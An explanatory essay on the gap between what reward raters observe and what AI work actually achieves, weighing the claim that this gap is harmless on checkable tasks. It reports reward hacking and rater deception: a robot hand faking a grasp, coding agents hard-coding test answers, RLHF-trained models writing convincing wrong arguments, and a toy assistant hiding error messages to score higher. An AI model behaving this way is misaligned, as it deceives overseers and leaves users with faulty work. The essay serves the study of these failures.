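# Whether the gap between appearances and outcomes matters for tasks humans can verify

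## What raters see, what happens, and the claim in dispute

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having it attempt a task many times and giving each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply this method to language models such as ChatGPT and Claude after those models have learned to predict text. In chess or Go, the rules of the game determine the reward. Most useful work has no such rules, so a person or a program has to look at something the system produced and score that.

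The score therefore depends on an observation, such as a reply, a set of test results, a report or a camera picture. The outcome, meaning what the work actually did, may be different. A summary can read smoothly and misstate the document, and a program can pass its tests and then lose a customer's data. AI safety researchers have worried about this gap for at least a decade, but they disagree about which tasks it matters for. One view is that the gap is harmless as long as people can check the AI system's work, and becomes dangerous only when nobody can.

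### How people and programs set the reward

The person or program whose judgment sets the reward is the rater. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rater is a person, at least at the start. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games without giving them a score. Contractors watched pairs of film clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. A typical pair took them three to five seconds. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It assigns a number to each moment of behavior, and if the numbers for two clips add up to R1 and R2, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

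exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

When the reward model scores one behavior a point higher than another, it predicts that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, the figure is about 88%. The robot then practices using the reward model's scores while people keep supplying new comparisons. People rated less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest.

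Training on human comparisons is attractive because people often recognize what they want more easily than they can write it down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. Chatbot developers use the same method with text instead of video, so a worker reads two replies and picks the better one. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection among its crowd workers' jobs.

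The other common arrangement replaces the rater with a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to one problem. A checking program compares each answer with an answer key, or runs each piece of code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the usual version, the training procedure subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. Suppose a model writes eight programs and three pass. Each passing program gets about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. If one of the three passed only because the tests omitted the input that breaks it, it still gets +1.29, the same as the two correct programs.

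Software tests often come from real projects. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's language models, describes a pipeline that takes a repair that a project's maintainers accepted, separates it from its accompanying tests, and returns the software to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The model then attempts its own repair and is rewarded according to whether it passes the tests. The Qwen Team regards any such test as a stand-in for what the person wanted.

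Both arrangements base the reward on what is observed. The 2017 paper defines its reward function over observations and actions only. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper on RLHF, distinguishes the states of the world from the human's observations. The human sees only the observations and has to estimate from them how good the behavior was. So two courses of events that look identical to the rater earn the same rating on average, however much they actually differ. Software tests have a similar limit. They cover only the inputs that somebody wrote down, and they run on the finished code, so a repair that the model worked out scores the same as one it copied from the project's public page.

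*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for the field, illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot. The robot's task is to make the office actually clean, but it can check this only "through imperfect perceptions". If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes.

### The hand in front of the ball

Something close to this happened in the 2017 experiments. Raters watched film of a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object. According to OpenAI, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues collected around 60 cases of systems that met an objective as written but not as intended, and their *Specification gaming* (2020) describes the hand as hovering.

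The raters made this error because a flat picture gives little information about how far things are from the camera. A hand some way in front of a ball can cover the same patch of the screen as a hand closed around it. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between them, and any rater would have marked the clip down. OpenAI's researchers used a simpler remedy. They drew thick white lines into the scene, which let the raters judge depth.

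The raters were capable of judging this task, since anyone can tell whether a hand is holding a ball. The case therefore poses a problem for the view that the gap is harmless on easy tasks. It also gives that view some support, because the researchers noticed the trick and a small change to the picture fixed it. This behavior is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) presents the hand as the start of a series of cases that now includes coding agents that write the expected test answers directly into their programs.

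Adding cameras helps, up to a point. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people judge its plans by what the vault's camera will show. The system might find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. Christiano, Cotra and Xu favor setting up many independent sensors but are unwilling to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat them all, and because continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it is an unstable position anyway. Even the robot hand has a mild form of this problem. Fingers resting around the ball without gripping it would look right from both cameras, and the rater would have to see the robot lift the ball to know whether the hand had gripped it.

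### Three rewards and a name for the error

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three meanings of "the reward." One of their experiments, on programming problems, gives a concrete example of each.

| Reward | What it records | In the programming experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Whether the work was right | The program passes all the tests for the problem, 34 on average, which people wrote without a time limit |
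| Rater's judgment | Whether a person accepts the work | A student has ten minutes to decide whether the program is correct, and may write and run tests |
| Training proxy | A cheap stand-in for the rater's judgment | The program passes the two simplest tests |

Hardly anybody can afford the true reward, though everybody wants it, because it usually takes experts working without a time limit. Asking an ordinary rater about every attempt during training is also too expensive, so training uses a proxy. Wen and colleagues chose their two-test proxy after a pilot study in which subjects wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average and avoided complicated inputs. The proxy's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as one human's verdicts did with another's (0.63). The true reward correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. The proxy was therefore a good model of the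 raters, including their blind spots. Where a test program sets the reward directly, the rater's judgment and the proxy are the same.

Even the true reward involves a choice about what counts as good work. A program can pass thirty-four tests and still have a bug. Gupta and Joshi add that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a correct final answer, a correct answer reached through faulty steps counts as bad work.

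Bad work that passes a check is a false acceptance, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad work that passes:

P(the check accepts the work, given that the work is bad).

Most technical papers call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate. The opposite error, false rejection, is failing good work. The false acceptance rate is a share of the bad work, not of the accepted work. For example, suppose a check accepts all good programs and 15% of bad ones. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 programs right, the check passes those 600 and 60 of the 400 bad ones, so one in eleven rewarded programs is bad. On harder problems, the model might get only 50 right. The same check then passes 50 good programs and about 143 bad ones, so nearly three-quarters of the reward goes to bad work, even though the false acceptance rate is still 15%.

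### The claim, and who holds what

The claim in dispute is that rewarding what raters see does no harm on tasks where they can check the result, and that harm begins when AI systems can produce work that raters cannot check.

There are good reasons for the claim. When a rater catches an error, the reward falls and training pushes the system away from the error. If a check never accepts bad work or rejects good work, its reward equals the true reward on every attempt, leaving no gap to exploit. A system that aims for the rater's approval would then behave the same on that task as one that aims for the result. Imperfect checks may also improve with use. Krakovna and colleagues note that additional feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit inaccuracies in a reward model.

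Two researchers who helped to develop RLHF have defended a premise of this argument, that checking work is easier than producing it. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote of research and development that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in games, consumer products, most jobs and the reviewing of academic papers. The premise has critics, including the Qwen Team, which holds that checking has become the harder part for coding agents. Even if the premise is true, it does not establish the whole argument, because it does not imply that checking catches every error or that anybody pays for it.

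Neither Christiano nor Leike fully endorses the claim. Christiano also grants in his essay that there is probably no physically implemented reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about reward functions that get smarter as the system being trained does. Taken literally, his concession makes no exception for tasks that are easy to check, though it concerns a limit that no present system has reached. In 2022, Leike expected that models would at some point learn to fool their human evaluators, and he warned that inputs constructed by an adversary may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones.

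Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written at Anthropic, comes close to the second half of the claim. He writes that people can still read and understand what the models produce, and that the hard problem arrives when they no longer can on many tasks. But he also recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, was prone to hacking test cases. People could read that work and the fault still occurred, so the essay gives little support to the first half of the claim.

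### Three meanings of "can check"

Much of the disagreement depends on what "can check" means. A check may be possible in principle, meaning that some procedure would tell good work from bad, whatever resources it took. It may be practical, meaning that the rater has the time, money and expertise to carry it out. Or it may actually have been done on this piece of work before the reward was fixed. In his 2022 essay Leike mentions nutritional supplements, for which a check is possible but not practical for the shopper. A laboratory can measure what is in a pill, but a shopper without one can only take the pills and see how they feel. Supplements frequently lack the benefits or the ingredients that their makers claim.

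Suppose a company is training an AI system to keep the accounts of small businesses. Each month the system matches 1,200 payments against bank statements and receipts, then writes a one-page report with the totals and a statement that everything reconciles. One month, twelve payments don't match any bank statement or receipt, and the system files them under office expenses so that the totals will agree.

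Any accountant with the receipts could check this by tracing every payment, which would take 60 hours at three minutes each. The rater has twenty minutes, enough to trace six payments. Six payments picked at random will miss all twelve bad entries about 94% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the rater would have to trace about 265 payments, which would take more than 13 hours.

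Even the twenty-minute check may not happen. If people review one report in a hundred and a reward model scores the rest, nobody opens the receipts for the other 99. The reward model has learned from the reports that reviewers approved, which were tidy pages with matching totals. The proportion is plausible, since people saw less than 1% of the behavior in the 2017 experiments.

It makes sense, then, to call a task checkable only relative to a specified check that takes a specified amount of time, and only if that check rarely accepts bad work or rejects good work. A task is hard to check if every check that fits in the available time errs often or in a systematic direction. The monthly accounts, for example, are checkable in 60 hours but hard to check in twenty minutes.

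The claim's meaning depends heavily on what counts as a task humans can verify. If a check only has to be possible in principle, the robot hand is a counterexample. If someone must have done the check without error, the first half of the claim is true almost by definition but covers only a small part of the work on which developers train AI systems. The reading worth debating is that the check must be affordable, because then the answer depends on how often affordable checks fail and how training changes the system when they do. On that reading, the word "begins" also looks doubtful, because checks can get gradually worse as tasks get longer and budgets smaller, and harm may have no clear starting point.

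The claim therefore depends on these questions:

1. Is checking work easier than doing it, and by enough to fit the rater's budget?
2. How often do people accept bad work when they have little time or see only part of the evidence?
3. Do software tests and machine-checked proofs avoid such errors, or do they have errors of their own?
4. How much of the work that people want from AI systems is hard to check? If the share is small, even a serious problem might be a contained one.
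5. Does training treat a check's errors as random noise, or does it favor the particular errors that the check misses?
6. Does the conduct that a system learns on checked tasks carry over to tasks that nobody checks?
7. Can better methods, such as AI critics that point out flaws to a human rater, make more work checkable at a price people will pay?

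## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that checking work is much easier than doing it. He understood Yudkowsky to think that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend), and he answered that this does not fit practical experience in research and development. He gave no examples, and he added that his main hopes for alignment do not depend on the point.

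Leike gives examples of work that is easier to check than to do in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Football spectators can see which team is ahead without being able to play at that level. Companies spend far less time judging their employees than the employees spend working, and if those judgments carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet when NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the committees made the same decision on 77% of them.

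The time saving is large, about 80 to 1, but the agreement between committees is less impressive. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them. At 77% agreement, each would still reject nearly half of the papers the other accepts. Two committees can also agree because both overlooked the same flaw. Leike grants that academic research is notoriously hard to evaluate, and concludes only that his principle seems to hold at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The committee's decision determines whether a paper gets in, so the committee cannot be wrong about that outcome.

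Leike thinks these cases strongly suggest that alignment research is also easier to judge than to do, though he says they do not prove it. He adds that if it were not, a person who found a solution could not convince anybody else to use it.

The slogan that checking work is easier than doing it covers several different facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates three of them in research on language models. Recognizing a name on a list is easier than recalling it. Checking the solution to a hard puzzle takes less computation than finding one. And a model can rate a stronger model's writing above its own without being able to match it. Only the puzzle case has a precise mathematical theory, and Leike puts it first in his list.

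### P, NP and 300 friends

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, describes a hypothetical Meta employee whose boss asks for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If Facebook has three billion users, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names in a fraction of a second, because it only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

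Theorists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer fast. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a piece of evidence, like the list of friends, that a computer can check fast. Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer can ignore the evidence and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they do, no fast method exists for finding large groups of mutual friends, or for tens of thousands of equivalent problems, although all of them have fast checks.

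The idea that checking work is easier than doing it remains a belief. *The Future of Facts* says many problems are provably harder to solve than to check, which goes too far if the proof has to come from P ≠ NP, because nobody has proved that. AI systems have recently made progress on related questions. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Theorists had treated it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

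Another result, from October, reduced the supposed advantage of checking. It concerns 3-SAT, the NP problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list. According to the exponential-time hypothesis, finding one takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that refutes the hypothesis, because its number of steps grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every such c. The algorithm still takes far longer than checking, and it has no practical effect on finding solutions. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, and no computer could store a larger input.

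Even a proof that P ≠ NP would settle little about the work people give to AI systems. NP contains, by definition, only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. The proof would show that some of these questions are hard to solve, but not that any particular job is easy to check. The definition also covers evidence only for "yes" answers. If the employee reports that no group of 300 mutual friends exists, nobody knows of any short piece of evidence the boss could ask for. Much of what people want to know about finished work is negative in this way, for example that the accounts contain no false entries or that the program has no security holes.

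Most jobs are not mathematical problems. In the discussion under his *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the researcher John Wentworth, who disputes Christiano's view, gives the example of choosing a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a formula that only the best refrigerator satisfies. Another commenter answered that complexity theory doesn't address this difficulty. If Wentworth could write a scoring function for refrigerators, a computer could score every model in the shop and pick the best. More computing power would not give him the definition of "best" that he lacks.

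Sometimes the definition exists but depends on things the rater cannot see. A programmer in the same discussion can review a colleague's finished feature much faster than he could build it, but often cannot tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project. Seeing the outcome may not help either. Wentworth imagines a product with parts from 100 workers that fails if any one of them made a mistake. When it fails, each worker still doesn't know whether his own part was sound, and finding out would be a large and expensive project.

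### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth's best-known counterexample also comes from the theory of computation. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A program that prints "hello" and ends is one example. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Somebody could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore runs forever if H's output is that D halts, and halts if H's output is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

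Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts. A rater who asks for a program that halts, however, only has to judge the one they receive, and anyone can see that a program that just prints "hello" will stop. The halting example therefore fails as an argument about ordinary delegation, because a cooperative worker will normally hand over work that is plainly correct.

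The reply fails when the individual piece of work is hard to judge. Leike's exceptions to his own principle include encryption, where anybody can quickly encrypt a photograph of a dog but it is very hard to tell whether a given block of scrambled data contains a dog. A commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that the worker also has an advantage over the rater. A programmer can stick to methods he understands well, while the person checking the program has to cope with whatever methods the programmer chose.

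### Sending work back

A rater can refuse anything that is too hard to check and ask for something else. If the task was to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall and the pile is too close to six inches to judge, the rater can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. If a photograph is scrambled, the rater can ask its owner for the key. Both requests take almost no effort and make the check easy.

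Other work loses more when it is changed to make it easier to check. For example, a program might reshuffle a school's timetable until no teacher has two classes at once. It will stop only if such a timetable exists, which the rater may not know. The rater can ask for a version that gives up after an hour. That version will certainly stop, but it will sometimes miss a timetable that a longer search would have found.

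Leike imagines a model whose code depends on a reliable intuition that some number is prime, for which the model can offer no evidence. The rater would have to reject the code even if the intuition was right, because the code could contain a deliberate bug. In his more troubling medical example, an AI system might accurately predict how a new drug will affect the body without being able to explain why, and human trials would not detect very slow side effects. Refusing the drug would protect patients from a wrong prediction, but would deprive them of a treatment if the prediction was right. Leike thinks it is unclear how often such cases arise in practice. He says people would have to do the work themselves when they do arise and no better method is available.

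Refusing all work that a rater can't confirm does not make a task easy to check, because too much good work may be rejected. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are sound, and the rater can confirm 600 of those in the time available. If he refuses everything else, no bad program gets through, but he discards 300 sound ones, a third of all the sound programs. Asking the worker to try again helps only to the extent that the worker can produce versions that are easier to confirm.

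Refusal also protects a rater only when he knows that he is unsure. A commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguishes work that leaves the reviewer in doubt, which he can send back, from work that he confidently approves after overlooking something, and expects the second to be rare with a good reviewer. Leike describes a case in which even a good reviewer might fail. Someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would read the training code, find nothing odd and have no reason to ask for another version. Leike defends the general rule that checking is easier than doing, but he grants that if the reviewer cannot run a suspicious program for fear of what it might do, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

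Checking is easier with help from others. A reviewer who could never have found a security hole can often confirm it once somebody points to the line or demonstrates the flaw by breaking into the program. Like the list of 300 friends, the demonstration is short evidence for a "yes", in this case to the question of whether a flaw exists. No equally short evidence shows that a program has no flaws, so a reviewer who has fixed ten flaws that others found still cannot be sure that none remain.

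### The single-hose air conditioner

Wentworth's other argument, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, concerns the goods in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle, carpet and desk. He claims that close research into any one of them would usually reveal faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He did not notice these faults when he bought the goods, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. For example, his chair, desk and screen hold his head at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, and when his neck becomes sore hours later, the cause is not obvious.

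He and Christiano had earlier argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These machines take air from the room, use it to carry heat away and blow it out through the hose. On a hot day, warm outside air then leaks in through gaps around doors and windows to replace it. A buyer feels the cold air coming out of the machine but is unlikely to connect it with the warm air coming in elsewhere. A thermometer would help, but only a buyer who suspected the problem would think to compare the machine with a two-hose model.

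Several commenters replied that even a flawed product is a good purchase if it improves the buyer's life enough to justify its price, since buyers have far too little time to find every possible improvement. One said he can tell that a water bottle is watertight and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, though he couldn't make either. Another said that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers merits he hadn't known about. By this standard, even the single-hose air conditioner may be a good purchase if the alternative is a hot room.

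Another objection is that Wentworth attacked the wrong claim. Christiano holds that checking is easier than doing, and Wentworth's examples show at most that checking is not easy. A hidden fault in a keyboard would count against Christiano's claim only if building a better keyboard were easier than noticing the fault. One commenter doubts that Christiano even thinks checking is generally easy, since Christiano considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is good.

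This defends Christiano, but it weakens any argument that others might base on his remark. The claim that rewards based on appearances do no harm on checkable tasks holds only if raters have the resources to check the work and can check it accurately. Checking can be easier than doing the work without meeting either condition. Tracing all 1,200 payments in the small-business accounts takes 60 hours. Even if preparing the accounts took 120 hours, a rater with twenty minutes could not trace every payment.

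Another commenter objected that Wentworth had shown only that some properties are hard to verify, while suggesting that most or all of the important ones are. Wentworth answered that he was not making the broader claim. He argued that, for the risks that concern him most, a single property is enough to block delegation if people need it to survive the system and cannot easily verify it. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceiving its makers and whether it will build another AI system. A commenter replied that deception takes many forms and that people can check for some of them, which gives them evidence about the rest, but they did not settle how much. The standard of a good purchase seems right for a water bottle, but it is much less reassuring for a property whose absence would be fatal.

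### How stronger models change the check

The difficulty of checking depends on who did the work as well as on the task, though these arguments consider only the task. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open language models and GPT-4o both solve problems and judge solutions. The researchers took 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language from 12 benchmarks. All had known answers, which they withheld from the judges. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, from which the researchers selected eight, half of them right and half wrong where possible. A judge then reasoned about each selected solution in writing and declared it correct or incorrect.

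The judges recognized most of the correct solutions, but how well they detected wrong ones depended heavily on which model had written them. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems.

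To investigate the cause, the researchers had another model examine 98,782 wrong solutions. The weaker writers more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic errors or stopped without giving an answer. A stronger writer might miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, producing an orderly solution with a wrong result.

Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so a higher false acceptance rate does not necessarily mean more bad work gets through. The table below applies the two measured rejection rates to invented success rates, assuming that the judge accepts every correct solution.

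| Writer and task | Correct, per 100 solutions | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50 | 34 | 16 | 24% |
| Stronger model, same task | 90 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 8% |
| Stronger model, harder task | 50 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 45% |

On the same task, a person who used the stronger model would receive bad work less often, although the judge would contribute almost nothing to the improvement. But when people respond to better models by giving them harder tasks, the work contains as many errors as before, and the judge misses most of them.

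Using a stronger judge has limited benefit. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which amounts to redoing the task. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections examined involved a mistake in the judge's own answer. Better problem solvers were generally better judges, but on hard mathematics problems judging accuracy leveled off at about 65%, where random guessing would score 50%.

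These models are all weak by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The trend deserves more weight because it appeared in all three subjects and for nearly all the judges, including two that reasoned at length before judging. But the problems had definite answers and the judges were AI models, so the study does not measure how well people would judge open-ended work.

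A model that judges its own work has an additional handicap. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each answer. Judges were consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, even after the analysis accounted for some judges being more lenient and some answers being more convincing to all judges.

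### What an average leaves out

A false acceptance rate is an average over different kinds of bad work, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a check accepts 1% of careless errors and every error of one subtle kind. If a model produces 980 pieces of work with careless errors and 20 with subtle ones, the check accepts about 30 of the 1,000, or 3%. A better model might make only 20 careless errors and the same 20 subtle ones. The same check would then accept about 20 of 40 bad pieces, or 50%, even though about a third less bad work gets through.

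For this reason Christiano and Leike can be right that checking usually takes much less effort than doing, while Wentworth is right that some faults escape nearly every check. Even when checking is usually easier, a check can be arbitrarily bad at finding certain faults. Leike himself mentions programs that play Go better than any human but have simple weaknesses an opponent can exploit, which their excellent average results did not reveal.

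How much this matters depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. A household can live with an inefficient air conditioner, and a school can correct a bad timetable. But a bank that installs one program with a deliberate security hole may lose its customers' money, even if the same reviewer has approved many sound programs.

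## Human raters with too little time or information

Raters can miss errors they would have caught with more time or more of the evidence, as with the false entries in the small-business accounts. During training, rewarding a report that contains such entries also makes the system more likely to produce them again.

### A hidden error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* models a rater who sees only part of what happened. The rater assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the observation, then scores the observation by their average value, weighted by probability. Ordinary RLHF treats the resulting judgments as if the rater had seen everything, so it favors whatever behavior looks most valuable to the rater.

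The rater's score for a course of events may be higher than its true value (overestimation) or lower (underestimation). Averaged over everything the system does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

The paper defines two failures by comparison with the truly best behavior, and neither requires the system to intend anything. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better by increasing the rater's overestimation. In overjustification, the system reduces the rater's underestimation but does less valuable work. A doctoral student overjustifies if she spends her whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

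The main theorem covers cases where the behavior that looks best to the rater is not actually the best. In these cases, a system trained to perfection on the rater's judgments must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation because moving from the truly best behavior to the best-looking one lowers the true value and raises the apparent value, which requires overestimation to grow or underestimation to shrink. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

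In the paper's simplest example, an AI assistant installs a graphics card driver and may then try to install CUDA, software that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an option that discards error messages, so the log shows no error if an installation fails.

| After installing the driver | What the log shows about CUDA | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs correctly | Success | 11 |
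| The assistant stops without trying | Nothing | 1 |
| CUDA fails and the error appears | An error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the assistant hides the error | Nothing | −4 − r |

The number r measures how much the user minds a hidden failure. When the log shows nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability q, the score for this log is

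(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−4 − r) = 1 − q(5 + r).

A visible failure scores −4. Hiding the failure therefore scores better on average when 1 − q(5 + r) is greater than −4, or when q is less than 5/(5 + r). If r is 5, the assistant gains by hiding failures unless the rater suspects a hidden failure at least half the time.

Suppose r is 5, the installation works 60% of the time and the rater's suspicion is 20%. An assistant that shows its errors produces an average value of 5. One that hides them produces an average of only 3, but the rater scores it at 6.2, so training selects it.

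A more suspicious rater would prevent this, but suspicion causes other problems. If the installation works only 20% of the time, the assistant should stop after the driver, for a value of 1. A rater whose suspicion is 60% scores that at −5, because stopping looks the same as a failure with its errors hidden. Trying with errors visible scores −1 on average, so training teaches the assistant to make an attempt that isn't worth making, just to show that it has nothing to hide. No level of suspicion solves this case, because trying with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always scores better than stopping.

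A rater who knew exactly how often the system hid failures would score its behavior correctly on average, but the paper calls that case unrealistic. The training method could also take into account what the rater couldn't see. This correction produced the best behavior in three of four small simulations. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings could not distinguish the two cases.

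These toy examples assume a rater who has consistent values and weighs the possibilities sensibly. Real raters are often worse off. For example, a rater in a hurry may have all the evidence on the screen but not have time to read it.

### Three minutes for a long story

Wen and colleagues tested hurried raters on reading questions as well as the programming problems. Each reading question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that had tempted the most people. Three to five people with no time limit had determined which was correct. A language model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. A rater then had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage.

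The 35 raters for the reading questions were native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had good reason to be careful. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering rated the programs and had ten minutes for each.

The researchers trained small models, with about seven billion parameters, and compared their output before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. For the programming task, the reward was the two-test proxy.

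| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False acceptance rate | Raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false acceptance rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems cannot explain the increases. In the first reading setup, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time about a choice between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

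Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions for answers written before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people didn't produce the effect.

The raters' comments suggest how RLHF changed the model's answers. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate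 functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely more on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

### What the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for these experiments in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the story during training. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct.

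The model being trained also saw little of the story. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually had to guess, and RLHF could improve only its arguments. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. The models they trained gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

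They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2, the original model, cannot process texts that long, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In another run, the critics kept the new model and the new instructions but removed most of the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared even without the full story, so the new model or the new instructions must have contributed to its disappearance. This counts against the critics' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

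The critique has other limits. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the reading setup with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the study with human raters. Their repaired model still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how often a rater with three minutes would accept them.

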